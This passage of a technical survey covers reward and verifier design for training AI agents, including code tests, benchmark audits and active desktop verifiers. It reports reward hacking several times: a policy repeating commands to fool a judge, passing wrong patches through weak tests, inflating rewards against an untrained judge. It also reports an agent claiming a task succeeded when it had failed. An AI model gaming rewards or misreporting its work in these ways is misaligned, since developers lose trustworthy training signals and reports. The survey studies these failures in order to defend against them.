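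Each step's reward combines three signals. The outcome reward $\alpha$ is +1 if the task's own verifier accepts the run and −1 if it doesn't. The stage reward $\beta$ is +1 if the stage met its goal and −1 if it didn't. A tool-call signal can only penalize steps, for example for repeating the same command or running one that does nothing. Without a penalty, the reward for a step is

$$r = \alpha + w\beta$$

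where $w$ is 0.5 for a successful run and 0.2 for a failed one. A penalty lowers the reward to −1, unless it is already lower.

| Step in | Stage met its goal | Stage missed its goal | Penalized step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A successful run | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A failed run | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1 or −1.2 |

Wang and colleagues use these rewards only for groups where no runs succeeded or at least 75% did. In other groups, the outcomes already provide a useful comparison, so every step gets $\alpha$ alone. They also compare each step only with steps from the same kind of stage, so a file search isn't compared with the final test.

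The small weights are meant to make the stage rewards hard to exploit, but they offer little protection when every run in a group fails. The update then depends entirely on the stage rewards and penalties, and GRPO's rescaling cancels the small weight, as it does with the passage rewards for long documents. For example, if eight failed runs each have one unpenalized step in the repair stage and only one run meets the stage's goal, that run's step gets the same advantage as it would with a weight of 1.

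Those stage rewards are less formal than their name suggests, because a language model judges the conditions that code can't decide. Lean, the proof assistant, or a Python program checks the rest. Some conditions required repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, and a policy could exploit the judge by running the same test several times without fixing anything.

After 30 steps of training on code-repair tasks without the tool-call penalties, a 9B model solved 49.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, compared with 56.0% for a model trained with them. The model trained without penalties also repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model, and its trajectories filled with placeholder commands and repeated reads that contributed little to a solution. With the penalties, Wang and colleagues saw almost none of the penalised behaviour, though this doesn't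 rule out tricks that the penalties don't cover.

The full training raised the 9B model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 44.0% to 64.2%. A stronger 27B model gained only 1.2 points there, but rose from 69.6% to 77.3% on TerminalBench-2.1, a set of command-line tasks. These gains include the effect of reinforcement learning in general. In a more direct comparison over 30 training steps, GRPO with outcome rewards alone improved for 15 steps and then fell back to about its starting level by step 20, while the full method kept improving. That comparison changed both the rewards and how the algorithm groups steps, so it doesn't show how much the stage rewards alone contributed.

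Wang and colleagues also followed one task, regex-chess, through training. The 27B model failed it until step 120, but the share of stages that met their goals rose from 2 of 8 to 4 of 7, 5 of 6 and finally 5 of 5, partly because the plans had fewer stages. A policy that writes its own plan could raise its stage rewards by setting easier goals. The method limits this incentive by training the planning steps only on the final outcome.

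### Writing a verifier for each new task automatically

Zhang and colleagues' *Veritas* has a coding agent write the verifiers. The agent receives the task and the starting state, but no reference solution or example attempts. A program then runs the verifier. If the verifier crashes or accepts something known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting state, the agent gets one chance to repair it. This covers only the half of UI-Mate's minimum test that checks whether the verifier rejects wrong states, because without a reference solution there is no known correct finished state to check that it accepts.

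*Veritas* gives the coding agent the evidence header, the library of unstated rules and the nine principles described earlier. The library has 19,603 entries, which the agent searches as files so that irrelevant rules don't end up in the verifier. On τ²-bench, removing the library lowered agreement with the official verdicts from 0.79 to 0.47, while removing the evidence header lowered it to 0.73.

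In one airline task, a customer asked for a basic-economy ticket with all her free baggage. Without the library, a coding agent assumed that basic economy included no free bags, so its verifier rejected a correct booking with one free bag. With the *Veritas* additions, the same agent found a rule that based the allowance on membership level. The customer was entitled to one free bag as a silver member, so the new verifier accepted the booking.

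Another task asked for a program to locate damage on a metal plate. It started with a placeholder that always gave the centre of the plate as its answer. A verifier written without the additions checked only that the answer was a point on the plate, so it accepted the placeholder. The *Veritas* verifier simulated damage at three known points and checked whether the program found them.

Zhang and colleagues compared *Veritas* with seven ordinary coding agents using the same language model, GLM-5.2. A score of 1 again means perfect agreement with the official verdicts, and 0 means chance agreement. A missing verdict counts as an error.

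| Benchmark | Best ordinary agent | *Veritas* |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, customer service | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified, code repair | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science, scientific computing | 0.47 | 0.55 |

The lead on any one benchmark is small. On τ²-bench, two identical runs of an ordinary agent differed by 0.08, which is more than the lead there. Leading on all four benchmarks is better evidence, especially since the researchers added the last two after finalizing the design. But the result depends on the model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own coding agent wrote better verifiers on all three benchmarks that allowed a comparison.

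Most of the remaining errors were false negatives. On Terminal-Bench, the *Veritas* verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. If a verifier rejects every correct solution to a task, the policy can't learn the task from it, and any reward comes from wrong rollouts. A developer with even one correct solution could filter out many such verifiers by checking whether they accept it, which is the other half of UI-Mate's test. Zhang and colleagues haven't yet used the generated verifiers to improve an agent, and most of their test attempts were constructed, so the agreement scores may not predict how well training would go.

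### When the reference goes out of date

References for live websites can become wrong when the sites change. Suppose a task asks for the price of a desk lamp, and the answer key from January lists €39. If the shop charges €45 by June, every rollout that reads the page correctly is marked wrong, which is a false negative. A rollout that answers €39 from memory is marked correct, and training reinforces this false positive. A reference action can also become outdated, for instance when the shop replaces a menu with a search box.

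The developer usually can't check the final state either, because the website's database belongs to someone else. Simulated sites avoid both problems but are less realistic. *ARE* cites the web's constant change as a reason to build simulated environments, and *OpAgent* (2026) trains on a mix of live websites and self-hosted copies.

*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on live websites with a judge that needs no stored answer. The judge receives the task, the agent's final response, recent screenshots and the history of tool calls. After each action, the history includes a short message, based on changes in the page, that describes the result, such as a new tab or a failed scroll. A run earns a positive reward only if its format is valid and the judge marks the task as complete.

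This removes the stale key, but the judge has only what appeared during the agent's run. If the agent never sorted the results by price, the screenshots may not show that a cheaper lamp was available. A judge that relies on its own memory of the shop could still be using outdated information.

A 4B model's average score on three sets of live-web tasks rose from 39.3% to 52.0% after it learned from 412 successful demonstrations, and then to 68.4% after reinforcement learning on about 2,200 tasks. GPT-4.1 was the judge. A typical run needed 43,200 verdicts, which cost about $545 in total, or 1.3 cents per verdict.

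To avoid that cost, Yang and colleagues trained an 8B judge on GPT-4.1's verdicts for 12,500 rollouts. It agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 new rollouts. This doesn't show how often its verdicts were correct, since any mistake the two judges share counts as agreement. A policy trained with the smaller judge averaged 68.3%, almost the same as before, but it scored 5.2 points lower on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on popular websites, and 4.7 points higher on the shopping tasks in DeepShop.

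When an 8B judge without this training was used, the policy's reward rose higher than with the other judges, but its success rate on the test tasks fell well below what it achieved with them. Yang and colleagues identify this as reward hacking. The two small judges were similar in size, so the difference probably came from the training on real rollouts.

Live websites add failures that the policy didn't cause. A site may block one rollout as a suspected bot and allow the next. If a blocked rollout earns zero, GRPO trains the policy away from the actions it took before the block. Yang and colleagues reduce the problem by excluding unstable sites and recording the cause of each failure. They also discard groups in which every rollout has the same reward. This removes groups in which the site blocked every rollout, but can leave those in which it blocked only some.

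Scores from different dates are also hard to compare because websites change. WebVoyager dates from January 2024, and Yang and colleagues caution that the sites may have changed enough since then to affect comparisons with earlier results.

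## Checking code changes with tests

Old code avoids the problem of references that go out of date. A software repository stores a project's files and their history, so a developer can restore a program as it was before someone fixed a particular bug. The programmer who fixed the bug often added tests for it.

### From a merged fix to a training task

Programmers usually propose a change to a shared project as a *pull request*, a set of edits that the project's maintainers review before merging it. Many pull requests respond to an *issue*, which is a written report of a bug or a missing feature. The Qwen team, in *The Verification Horizon*, uses an automated pipeline to turn such pairs into training tasks:

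1. Split the merged change into a fix patch, which edits the program, and a test patch, which edits the tests.
2. Restore the repository to its state before the change, inside a container with everything the program needs to run.
3. Apply the test patch and run the tests, which must fail.
4. Apply the fix patch as well and run the tests again, which must now pass.

If either run gives the wrong result, an agent repairs the setup. During training, the policy receives the task description and the old code, and earns a reward only if its own patch makes the tests pass.

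SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, has a second set of tests that pass before and after the original fix, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). These regression tests act as a frame condition by catching patches that break other functionality.

Requiring tests to fail before the fix and pass after it is UI-Mate's minimum test applied to code. This requirement has the same limitation, because it involves running the tests on only two versions of the program.

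### Weak tests and narrow tests

Suppose an ordering program charges €44.50 per part for any quantity, and an issue asks for a price of €42.50 per part on orders of 250 parts or more. The programmer who resolved the issue wrote a helper function, `gets_discount`, and used it to choose the price. The table shows which of four versions of the program would pass each of three possible tests.

| Version of the program | Price for 400 parts is €42.50 | `gets_discount` returns "true" for 400 | Prices for 249 and 250 parts are right |
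|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Original fix | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Correct patch without the helper | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Wrong patch without the helper: discount starts at 251 | Pass | Fail | Fail |

All three tests fail before the original fix and pass after it, so the pipeline would accept any of them. The test of 400 parts is *weak* because it accepts a patch that starts the discount one part too late. The test of the helper is *narrow* because it rejects a correct patch for lacking a function that the issue never mentioned. It also rejects the wrong patch, so a developer who only counted rejected wrong patches would think it was a good test.

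A narrow test can withhold reward from correct fixes and also reinforce arbitrary choices, such as the name of a helper function. If all eight rollouts in a group fix the price correctly but only one passes, because it happens to name a helper `gets_discount`, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38.

### The Qwen team's quality judge

Issues and tests often don't match because programmers wrote both for colleagues who knew the project. The Qwen team gives examples of instructions that are only a few words long or refer to a private chat, and of tests that check unrelated features or require the original programmer's typo in the output.

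To find such tasks before training, the team built a judge that examines the task instead of a rollout. The judge is an agent that can read the repository, run commands and inspect the tests. It answers two questions:

- Is the instruction clear enough for an agent to do the work?
- Do the tests check what the instruction asks for?

The team compared the judge's verdicts with human labels. The label names suggest that approval counts as the positive verdict. If so, precision is the share of the judge's approvals that people agreed with, and recall is the share of good tasks that the judge approved.

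| What the judge received | Clear instruction: precision / recall | Matching tests: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| The task and its tests | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| The same, with worked examples | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
| The same, with examples and the original fix | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

The harder question is whether the tests match, because the judge has to work out from the code what they cover. The percentages are consistent with a small benchmark in which 47 tasks have matching tests. If so, showing the judge the original fix led it to approve four more good tasks and three more bad ones. The team prefers this version for its better balance of precision and recall. But a developer with plenty of tasks might prefer the version without the fix, which has higher precision, because rejecting a good task only shrinks the training set, while approving a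 bad one leaves a faulty reward in it.

The team also had an internal model make several attempts at each task in SWE-ReBench, a public collection. Bad tasks were much more common among those the model never solved than among those it solved often. A task that no rollout solves may therefore be broken rather than difficult. Such tasks also waste computation, because they give GRPO no training signal.

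Filtering the training tasks with the judge improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. The team reports only training curves, not final scores, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The benchmarks also use tests from old pull requests, and those tests have some of the same faults.

### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks meant to be free of unfair tests. Three experts had reviewed each candidate task. For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

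They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of the original fix. For example, one set of tests imported a function by a name that the task description didn't mention, so many valid solutions failed before the tests could check their behaviour. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. One pull request had fixed three issues, but the description covered only one of them.

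Tests with these flaws can reward a model for what it remembers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. If a developer trains on public code with narrow tests, a policy that has seen the original fix can earn rewards that an equally good programmer who hasn't seen it would miss.

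OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. *SWE-Bench Pro* describes longer tasks, each reviewed by a professional engineer who clarified the description and removed ambiguous tests. OpenAI later audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while a separate review by five engineers per task put the number at 249. OpenAI therefore estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

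| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 500 tasks | 731 public tasks |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 286 flagged by an automated filter |
| Tasks judged flawed | At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 | 200 or 249 |
| Share of the full set | At least 16% | 27% or 34% |

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that a strong model struggled with, and the Qwen team's results suggest that such tasks are unusually likely to be bad. The SWE-bench Pro estimate covers the whole public set, but 445 of those tasks didn't get the same close review as the rest.

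Both audits examined benchmarks, not training sets. Training tasks often come from similar pull requests, but the developers of training sets filter tasks differently and usually can't afford to have several engineers review each one. The percentages are also shares of tasks with flaws, so they don't measure how many correct rollouts the tests would reject.

### Wrong patches that pass

The February audit started from failures, which makes narrow tests easier to find than weak ones. Finding weak tests means examining patches that passed. *SWE-ABS* (2026) gives two reasons why wrong patches pass: some tests never run the code that the patch affects, and others run it but check only superficial behaviour.

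This problem is older than language-model agents. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) cites an earlier study of automatic repair tools in which only 11 of 84 patches that passed their tests were correct. Those tools could use the tests while searching for a patch, but agents on SWE-bench can't see the tests, so the figure doesn't apply directly to them.

The most direct evidence on training data comes from *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026). Rajan examined the trajectories used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, whose developers had kept them because their patches passed the tests. For 873 patches that differed from the original fix, he ran the program with each version on the same inputs. The two versions behaved differently on at least one input in 60.7% of cases, and on an input that the issue described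 in 19.4%.

Two correct programs may give different results, for example by listing items in a different order. A model therefore reviewed the 19.4% of patches whose results differed, and judged 6.9% of all 873 patches to be wrong. A second model judged about 10.1% to be wrong, and the two agreed on 6.4%. The same method gave 5.4% for a second training set, R2E-Gym, and a stricter version gave 2.3% for a third, Open-SWE-Traces. No person labelled these cases. In 15 of the cases judged harmless, the policy's patch followed the issue more closely than the original fix did, so the original fix is also an imperfect standard.

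These percentages are shares of *accepted* patches, so they are not false-positive rates. Suppose the tests accept 100 patches and 7 are wrong. The false-positive rate is 10% if the policy produced 70 wrong patches in total, and 1% if it produced 700.

Repairing a benchmark's narrow tests may leave weak ones in place. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes how 23 engineers spent 404 hours repairing SWE-bench Pro problems that an automated audit had flagged. They checked each repair by having the task implemented again without access to the original solution, which helps expose narrow tests. According to Rajan, the project repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks. Claude Opus 5 now solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new set, so very few of the remaining tests can be impossible to pass.

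Yet when Rajan asked a model to write wrong patches that would pass the tests, he confirmed at least one for 23 of 100 sampled tasks. Each confirmed patch failed an additional test that the original fix passed. This result shows that the tests can accept wrong patches, not how often agents submit them. On another benchmark, DeepSWE, he found such patches for 9 of 112 tasks, but judged only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from leading models to be wrong. That share could rise during reinforcement learning if a policy discovers which wrong patches the tests accept.

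These counts don't establish the effect on training. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, weak tests raised the training reward without changing accuracy on new problems. Tests also can't show how a policy obtained its patch, so the Qwen team added a separate behaviour monitor.

### Tests written by models

Many code changes come without usable tests. In the real coding sessions collected in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), 57.9% of the reference fixes changed no test files. One alternative is to have a model write the tests.

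In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well such tests work. They collected 82,579 patches that coding agents had written for 619 tasks and used the official tests to label each patch correct or incorrect. They then asked coding agents to write tests from the issues and ran those tests on every patch.

| Agent that wrote the tests | Fail before the reference fix and pass after it | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with every verdict right |
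|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected more incorrect patches than any other model's, but they accepted only half of the correct ones. On the DeepSWE tasks, they rejected 96.8% of incorrect patches and accepted 34.3% of correct ones. A high rejection rate can mean that the tests are too narrow, as with the helper test in the pricing example.

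If a policy writes 100 patches and 20 are correct, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would accept about 10 of the correct patches and up to 9 of the 80 incorrect ones, based on its average rates. Nearly half of the rewards could therefore go to incorrect patches.

The last column is a strict standard, because each task has about 133 patches on average and one wrong verdict fails the task. Lu and colleagues also removed tasks for which most agents could easily write a test that failed before the fix and passed after it. Some disagreements may not be errors. In one case, a model's tests and the official tests differed on two behaviours that the issue didn't specify.

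Rajan found similar problems when he asked a model to write extra tests that would catch known wrong patches. Of 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the original fix. He also asked a model to judge whether each test would catch the wrong patch it was written for. He could check 61 of the judge's "yes" answers by running the tests, and only 31 were right. Running a new test on both the original fix and the wrong patch takes little effort by comparison, and relies much less on a model's judgement.

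Gupta and Joshi conclude that ordinary test suites mostly err by accepting wrong programs, while tests written by models mostly err by rejecting correct ones. They base the claim about model-written tests on Rajan's figure, and the results of Lu and colleagues support it. The claim about ordinary tests is less secure because OpenAI found many narrow ones. The proportion of each error found in an audit depends partly on whether the auditors start with patches that failed or patches that passed.

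*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* sets three conditions for model-written tests. They must accept the reference fix in three fresh runs, fail on the original code, and reject several deliberately wrong versions of the fix. The model that writes the tests never sees the code of those wrong versions. If the tests accept one, the model is told only which requirement it violates, what triggers the fault and what should go wrong. This discourages tests that only detect particular lines of code. But none of the three conditions involves a second correct patch, so tests too narrow to accept other correct fixes could still meet them all.

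### CodeMidas: tasks from source code alone

*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds training tasks without using issues, pull requests or existing tests. An agent chooses a working feature in an open-source project, removes the code behind it, and writes a description of what the feature should do. The removed code serves as the reference solution.

Another agent writes tests by running the original program and recording what it does. Copying every detail of its behaviour would make the tests too narrow, so an agent reviews each check against the description. For example, if the description requires a certain type of error but doesn't specify the message, the tests check only the type. The pipeline rejects a task if a check depends on a private name and has no substitute based on behaviour.

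The tests must then fail in two fresh containers with the feature missing and pass in four with the reference solution restored. Repeating the runs helps catch tests whose results vary by chance. After that, Ye and colleagues filter the tasks in three ways:

- An agent searches for leftover material that would reveal the solution, and the pipeline rejects tasks where it finds any that would let a policy skip the work.
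- A coding agent attempts each task four times, and a reviewing agent compares its solutions with the description and the test results. Tasks with apparent false positives or false negatives are dropped.
- A strong model attempts each task several times, and only tasks with both successes and failures remain.

Comparing solutions directly addresses the problem of narrow tests, because the coding agent may solve the task differently from the original programmer. How well this works depends on the reviewing agent, whose error rate Ye and colleagues don't report. Requiring both successes and failures removes tasks that are never solved, a group in which the Qwen team found many bad tasks. It also removes good tasks that are too hard for the model used in the screening.

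The pipeline produced 5,545 tasks from 3,185 projects. Training Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 on them with GRPO raised its DeepSWE score from 10.0% to 21.7% and its Terminal-Bench score from 63.7% to 72.2%. To see how much the checks contributed, Ye and colleagues also trained on about 8,000 tasks that had not gone through the cleaning, the repeated runs or any of the three filters.

| Training tasks | DeepSWE | Held-out CodeMidas tasks |
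|---|---|---|
| About 8,000, unfiltered | 17.1% | 40.2% |
| 1,000, filtered | 17.6% | 41.3% |
| 3,000, filtered | 19.1% | 43.2% |
| 5,545, filtered | 21.7% | 44.7% |

Training on even 1,000 filtered tasks gave slightly better results on both measures than training on 8,000 unfiltered ones. But on SWE-bench Pro, the full filtered set led the unfiltered one by only 0.6 points. The held-out CodeMidas tasks also passed through the same filters, which gives the filtered sets some advantage on them.

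More reliable tests are only one possible reason for the improvement. Removing tasks that a strong model always or never solves probably leaves more groups with mixed rewards. GRPO can learn from these groups even if the tests are no more accurate. Separating the two effects would take another training run on tasks of the same difficulty, but without the checks on the tests.

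## Letting the verifier inspect the finished work

A test suite checks a patch by running it, but most desktop and website tasks come without tests. The verifier then often has only the trajectory, which may not show whether the work succeeded.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. A user asks an agent to switch a Linux computer to Do Not Disturb mode. The agent opens the notification panel, where the switch is off, and tries to click it. The panel closes, perhaps because it timed out or the click missed. The last screenshot shows an ordinary desktop, and the agent reports success.

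The researchers' verifier continued from there. It detected a desktop notification that Do Not Disturb should have hidden, so it reopened the panel and found the switch still off. It confirmed this with shell commands and marked the run as a failure.

### Passive and active verification

A *passive* verifier judges only the record of a run, such as its screenshots and actions. An *active* verifier can also open files, run commands or click through the application after the agent stops. A scripted state check also examines the environment, but someone has to write the script for each task in advance, whereas an active verifier chooses where to look.

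*Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests such verifiers on 321 desktop runs. Only 40 involve tasks that a verifier can usually judge from the screen. Another 192 require it to inspect an output file, such as a presentation exported as an image, and the other 89 depend on hidden settings. The researchers favoured tasks with hidden evidence, so these proportions don't describe desktop work in general.

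The invoice task has the same problem. If the agent types €42.50 into the accounting form, the screenshot shows the right price, but the database still holds €44.50 until the agent saves the record.

### How VeriCUA decides what to check

*VeriCUA* (October 2026) divides active verification between two models. A trainable Judge decides what to check and when to stop, and a Probe with fixed weights operates the application:

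1. The Judge reads the task, the agent's actions and the latest screenshots. It writes three to five checks and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved.
2. If every check is satisfied, the verdict is success. If any is violated, the verdict is failure.
3. Otherwise, the Judge sends the unresolved checks to the Probe, which has up to 15 steps to find evidence. The Probe returns a new status for each check it can settle, with a screenshot.
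4. The Judge updates its checks and gives a verdict or asks for one more round of probing.

The Judge never receives the Probe's full trajectory. It is also instructed to accept the Probe's findings unless a screenshot clearly contradicts them, so a mistake by the Probe can easily make the reward wrong.

Whether inspection works can depend on the choice of checks. One task required speaker notes on every slide of a presentation. When GPT-5.4 acted as the Judge, its check called for a slide-by-slide comparison, and the Probe kept scrolling without reaching an answer. The trained Judge's check was to look for a slide without notes, and one such slide was enough to establish failure. In another task, the agent had to disable a setting called Presenter Console. Given a check that named only the setting, the Probe searched for nine steps and failed to find it. The trained Judge's check also named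 the menu, and the Probe found the setting in two steps.

### One attempt for each final state

GRPO can compare an agent's rollouts because the developer resets the computer before each one. The verifier, however, starts from whatever state the agent left, which can be hard to recreate. Repeating the agent's actions may lead to a different state, and two computers with identical screenshots may differ in an unsaved edit. The Probe's own clicks also change the state, so a second attempt would start from a different one. Copying the whole virtual machine would preserve the original state, but Cui and colleagues found that restoring such copies takes a lot of time and storage.

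*VeriCUA* therefore trains on one verification attempt for each final state. With no second attempt for comparison, it can't tell whether probing was necessary, so the reward has to encourage the Judge to probe only when it needs to. A program records the true outcome before the Probe acts, and the Judge's reward depends on whether its verdict was right and whether it used the Probe.

| Judge's verdict | Used the Probe | Reward | Advantage in a batch with one of each |
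|---|---|---|---|
| Right | No | +1.0 | +1.36 |
| Right | Yes | +0.7 | +0.97 |
| Wrong | Yes | −0.3 | −0.31 |
| Wrong | No | −0.7 | −0.82 |
| Unresolved or unreadable | Either | −1.0 | −1.20 |

The training algorithm, REINFORCE++, scales rewards as GRPO does, but across a whole batch of attempts on different final states. Some states are easier to judge, so each advantage depends partly on which state the Judge happened to receive.

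The rewards also set a price on looking. Let $a$ be the probability that an immediate verdict is right, and $b$ the probability that a verdict after probing is right. The average rewards are

$$a - 0.7(1-a) = 1.7a - 0.7 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.7b - 0.3(1-b) = b - 0.3,$$

so probing pays only if $b > 1.7a - 0.4$. If an immediate verdict has a 70% chance of being right, probing must raise that chance above 79%. Once the chance of being right exceeds about 82%, probing doesn't pay even if it always gives the right answer. The schedule thus trains the Judge to tolerate an error rate of up to about 18% to save computation. A developer who wanted fewer errors could raise the reward for a right verdict after probing.

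### How often the verdicts matched

*VeriCUA* tested a Judge with 4 billion parameters on 414 desktop runs from OSWorld, 100 phone runs from MobileWorld and 100 website runs from WebArena-Verified. Each benchmark's executable checks supply the correct outcome. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that agreed with those checks over four trials. All three Judges used the same Probe on each benchmark, and GPT-5.4 also received two examples of well-written checks.

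| Judge | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 4B model | 73.73 | 73.50 | 61.50 | 69.58 |
| GPT-5.4 with examples | 81.40 | 66.25 | 58.50 | 68.72 |
| Trained 4B model | 82.00 | 77.50 | 62.75 | 74.08 |

The average gives each benchmark equal weight, although two thirds of the runs came from OSWorld, where the trained Judge led GPT-5.4 by only 0.6 points. Weighting every run equally narrows the Judge's overall lead from 5.4 points to 2.9. Still, the Judge was trained only on OSWorld, so its larger leads on the other two benchmarks suggest it learned something general about checking. On average, about a quarter of its verdicts disagreed with the executable outcomes, and on websites more than a third did.

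The trained Judge used 47.6% to 59.8% fewer Probe tokens than GPT-5.4, depending on the benchmark. These figures leave out the Judge's own tokens, which are hard to compare between models. The size of the Probe hardly mattered. Agreement on OSWorld was 82.07% with a 4B Probe and 82.00% with a 35B one.

Access to the live computer helped. Without the Probe, the trained Judge's agreement on OSWorld was 74.09%. Most of the improvement from probing came in the first round. The single-attempt reward contributed less. Training the Judge to imitate about 1,270 successful verifications by a larger model, Kimi-K2.6, had already raised its agreement from 73.73% to 79.41%. Reinforcement learning then added 2.59 points, less than a third of the total gain, to reach 82.00%.

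All these figures exclude runs with unstable outcomes. The researchers repeated each agent's actions six times and kept the run only if all six repetitions had the same outcome and very similar final screens. Shi and colleagues used a looser test, with three repetitions, and lost only 6 of their 327 candidates, so the stricter test may not have removed many runs. But a pop-up or an unsaved edit can make a run hard to repeat and hard to inspect. Agreement could therefore be lower during training, when a developer can't discard difficult runs so easily.

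### Agents trained on the verdicts

The researchers then trained a 4B agent on 206 single-application tasks, using the trained Judge's verdicts as GRPO rewards. They measured how many tasks the agent solved at least once in four attempts. The held-out tasks each required several applications.

| Source of rewards | All 280 tasks | 74 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (agent before training) | 43.93% | 17.57% |
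| Untrained Judge with Probe | 45.71% | 20.27% |
| Trained Judge with Probe | 47.14% | 22.97% |

The gains are 3.21 points overall (nine more solved tasks) and 5.40 points on the held-out tasks (four more). The trained Judge led to only four more solved tasks than the untrained one, two of them held out. Differences this small could easily come from chance. The comparison also lacks an agent trained on the executable checks, which would have shown how much the wrong verdicts hurt performance.

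The Judge's verdicts matched the executable checks in 81.4% of cases during this training, and it tried to use the Probe in about 4%. The false-negative rate was 4.6%, and the Judge left 0.4% of cases unresolved. Most of the errors must therefore have been false positives, in which the Judge rewarded a run that the executable check rejected, and these must have made up more than 13% of all verdicts. If half of the runs had failed, the false-positive rate would have been over 27%.

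The Judge probed so rarely that nearly all of these verdicts were passive. This fits the reward schedule, under which probing no longer raises the expected reward once an immediate verdict is about 82% likely to be right. A Judge can learn to inspect well but still inspect too rarely for training.

### Starting with the cheapest evidence

VAGEN, which Cui and colleagues published in February 2026, leaves the whole job to one prompted model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another model first condenses the agent's log. It keeps what the agent saw and did but drops its plans, which may contain false claims. The verifier then works through three stages and stops as soon as it has enough evidence:

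1. It reads the summary and the last screenshot.
2. It opens earlier screenshots that seem relevant.
3. It inspects the computer with shell commands, Python code or clicks.

Cui and colleagues tested it on 361 OSWorld tasks attempted by an agent that also used Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared it with a passive judge that saw the agent's actions and its last 15 screenshots, and with ProRe, an earlier active verifier in which one model assigns probing tasks to another.

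| Verifier | Agreement with test scripts | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Passive judge | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| ProRe | 80.2% | 87.3% |
| VAGEN | 83.1% | 92.9% |

The two columns differ because the scripts rejected valid work. Two researchers reviewed every run the scripts marked as a failure and agreed that 34 were successes. In one, the agent had to name a photo after the mountain in it. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only a few other versions of the name. The team also reviewed every run the scripts accepted and found no false positives.

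*VeriCUA* used OSWorld's executable checks as well, so some of its apparent errors may have been correct verdicts. Its training would also have penalised the Judge for accepting valid work that a script rejected.

The human labels imply that VAGEN accepted about 14 of 125 failed runs by a stronger agent, a false-positive rate of 11%. For a weaker agent, the rate was about 5%. But far more of the weaker agent's runs failed, so 11.5% of its accepted runs were failures, compared with 6% for the stronger agent.

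Cui and colleagues argue that verification is easier than doing the task, because their verifier agreed with the scripts 83.1% of the time while the agent succeeded 55.9% of the time. The comparison is misleading because a verifier that accepted every run would also have agreed with the scripts 55.9% of the time.

Removing all the tools for inspecting the computer lowered the verifier's agreement with the scripts from 83.1% to 78.5%. Removing only the ability to click and type lowered it to 79.4%, while removing only shell and Python lowered it to 82.0%. Most of the benefit of inspection therefore came from operating the applications, although shell commands reduced the number of steps.

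They also trained a 7B agent with GRPO on 6,000 synthetic desktop tasks. VAGEN's rewards raised its success rate on OSWorld-Verified from 22.4% to 34.3%, 3.8 points more than ProRe's did. This gain can't be fairly compared with the much smaller one from *VeriCUA*'s rewards, because the agents, training tasks and success measures differed.

VAGEN seems to need a capable model. In *VeriCUA*'s tests, VAGEN with a 4B model agreed with OSWorld's checks only 65.34% of the time, compared with 73.73% for *VeriCUA*'s own method before training.

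### Turning the evidence into a verdict

A separate system from researchers at Google and the University of Hong Kong, also called *VeriCUA* and dated October 2026, uses prompted models and adds rules for what each piece of evidence can prove. It treats the trajectory, the current screen, and saved data such as files and databases as separate kinds of evidence. The verifier can use the agent's claim to have finished to decide where to look, but never as sufficient proof that a requirement was met.

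The Google system explores the application before listing its requirements, because it may lack information about where a program stores its files. It must not turn what it finds into a new requirement. If notes usually go into a certain folder, the system can look there, but the agent doesn't fail for saving its note elsewhere unless the user named the folder.

To mark a requirement as unmet, the system needs evidence from at least two separate checks. If some requirements remain unsettled and none is unmet, it can abstain. On OSWorld, it gave a verdict on 78% of runs and was right in 88.7% of those.

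| Verifier on OSWorld | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Correct runs accepted |
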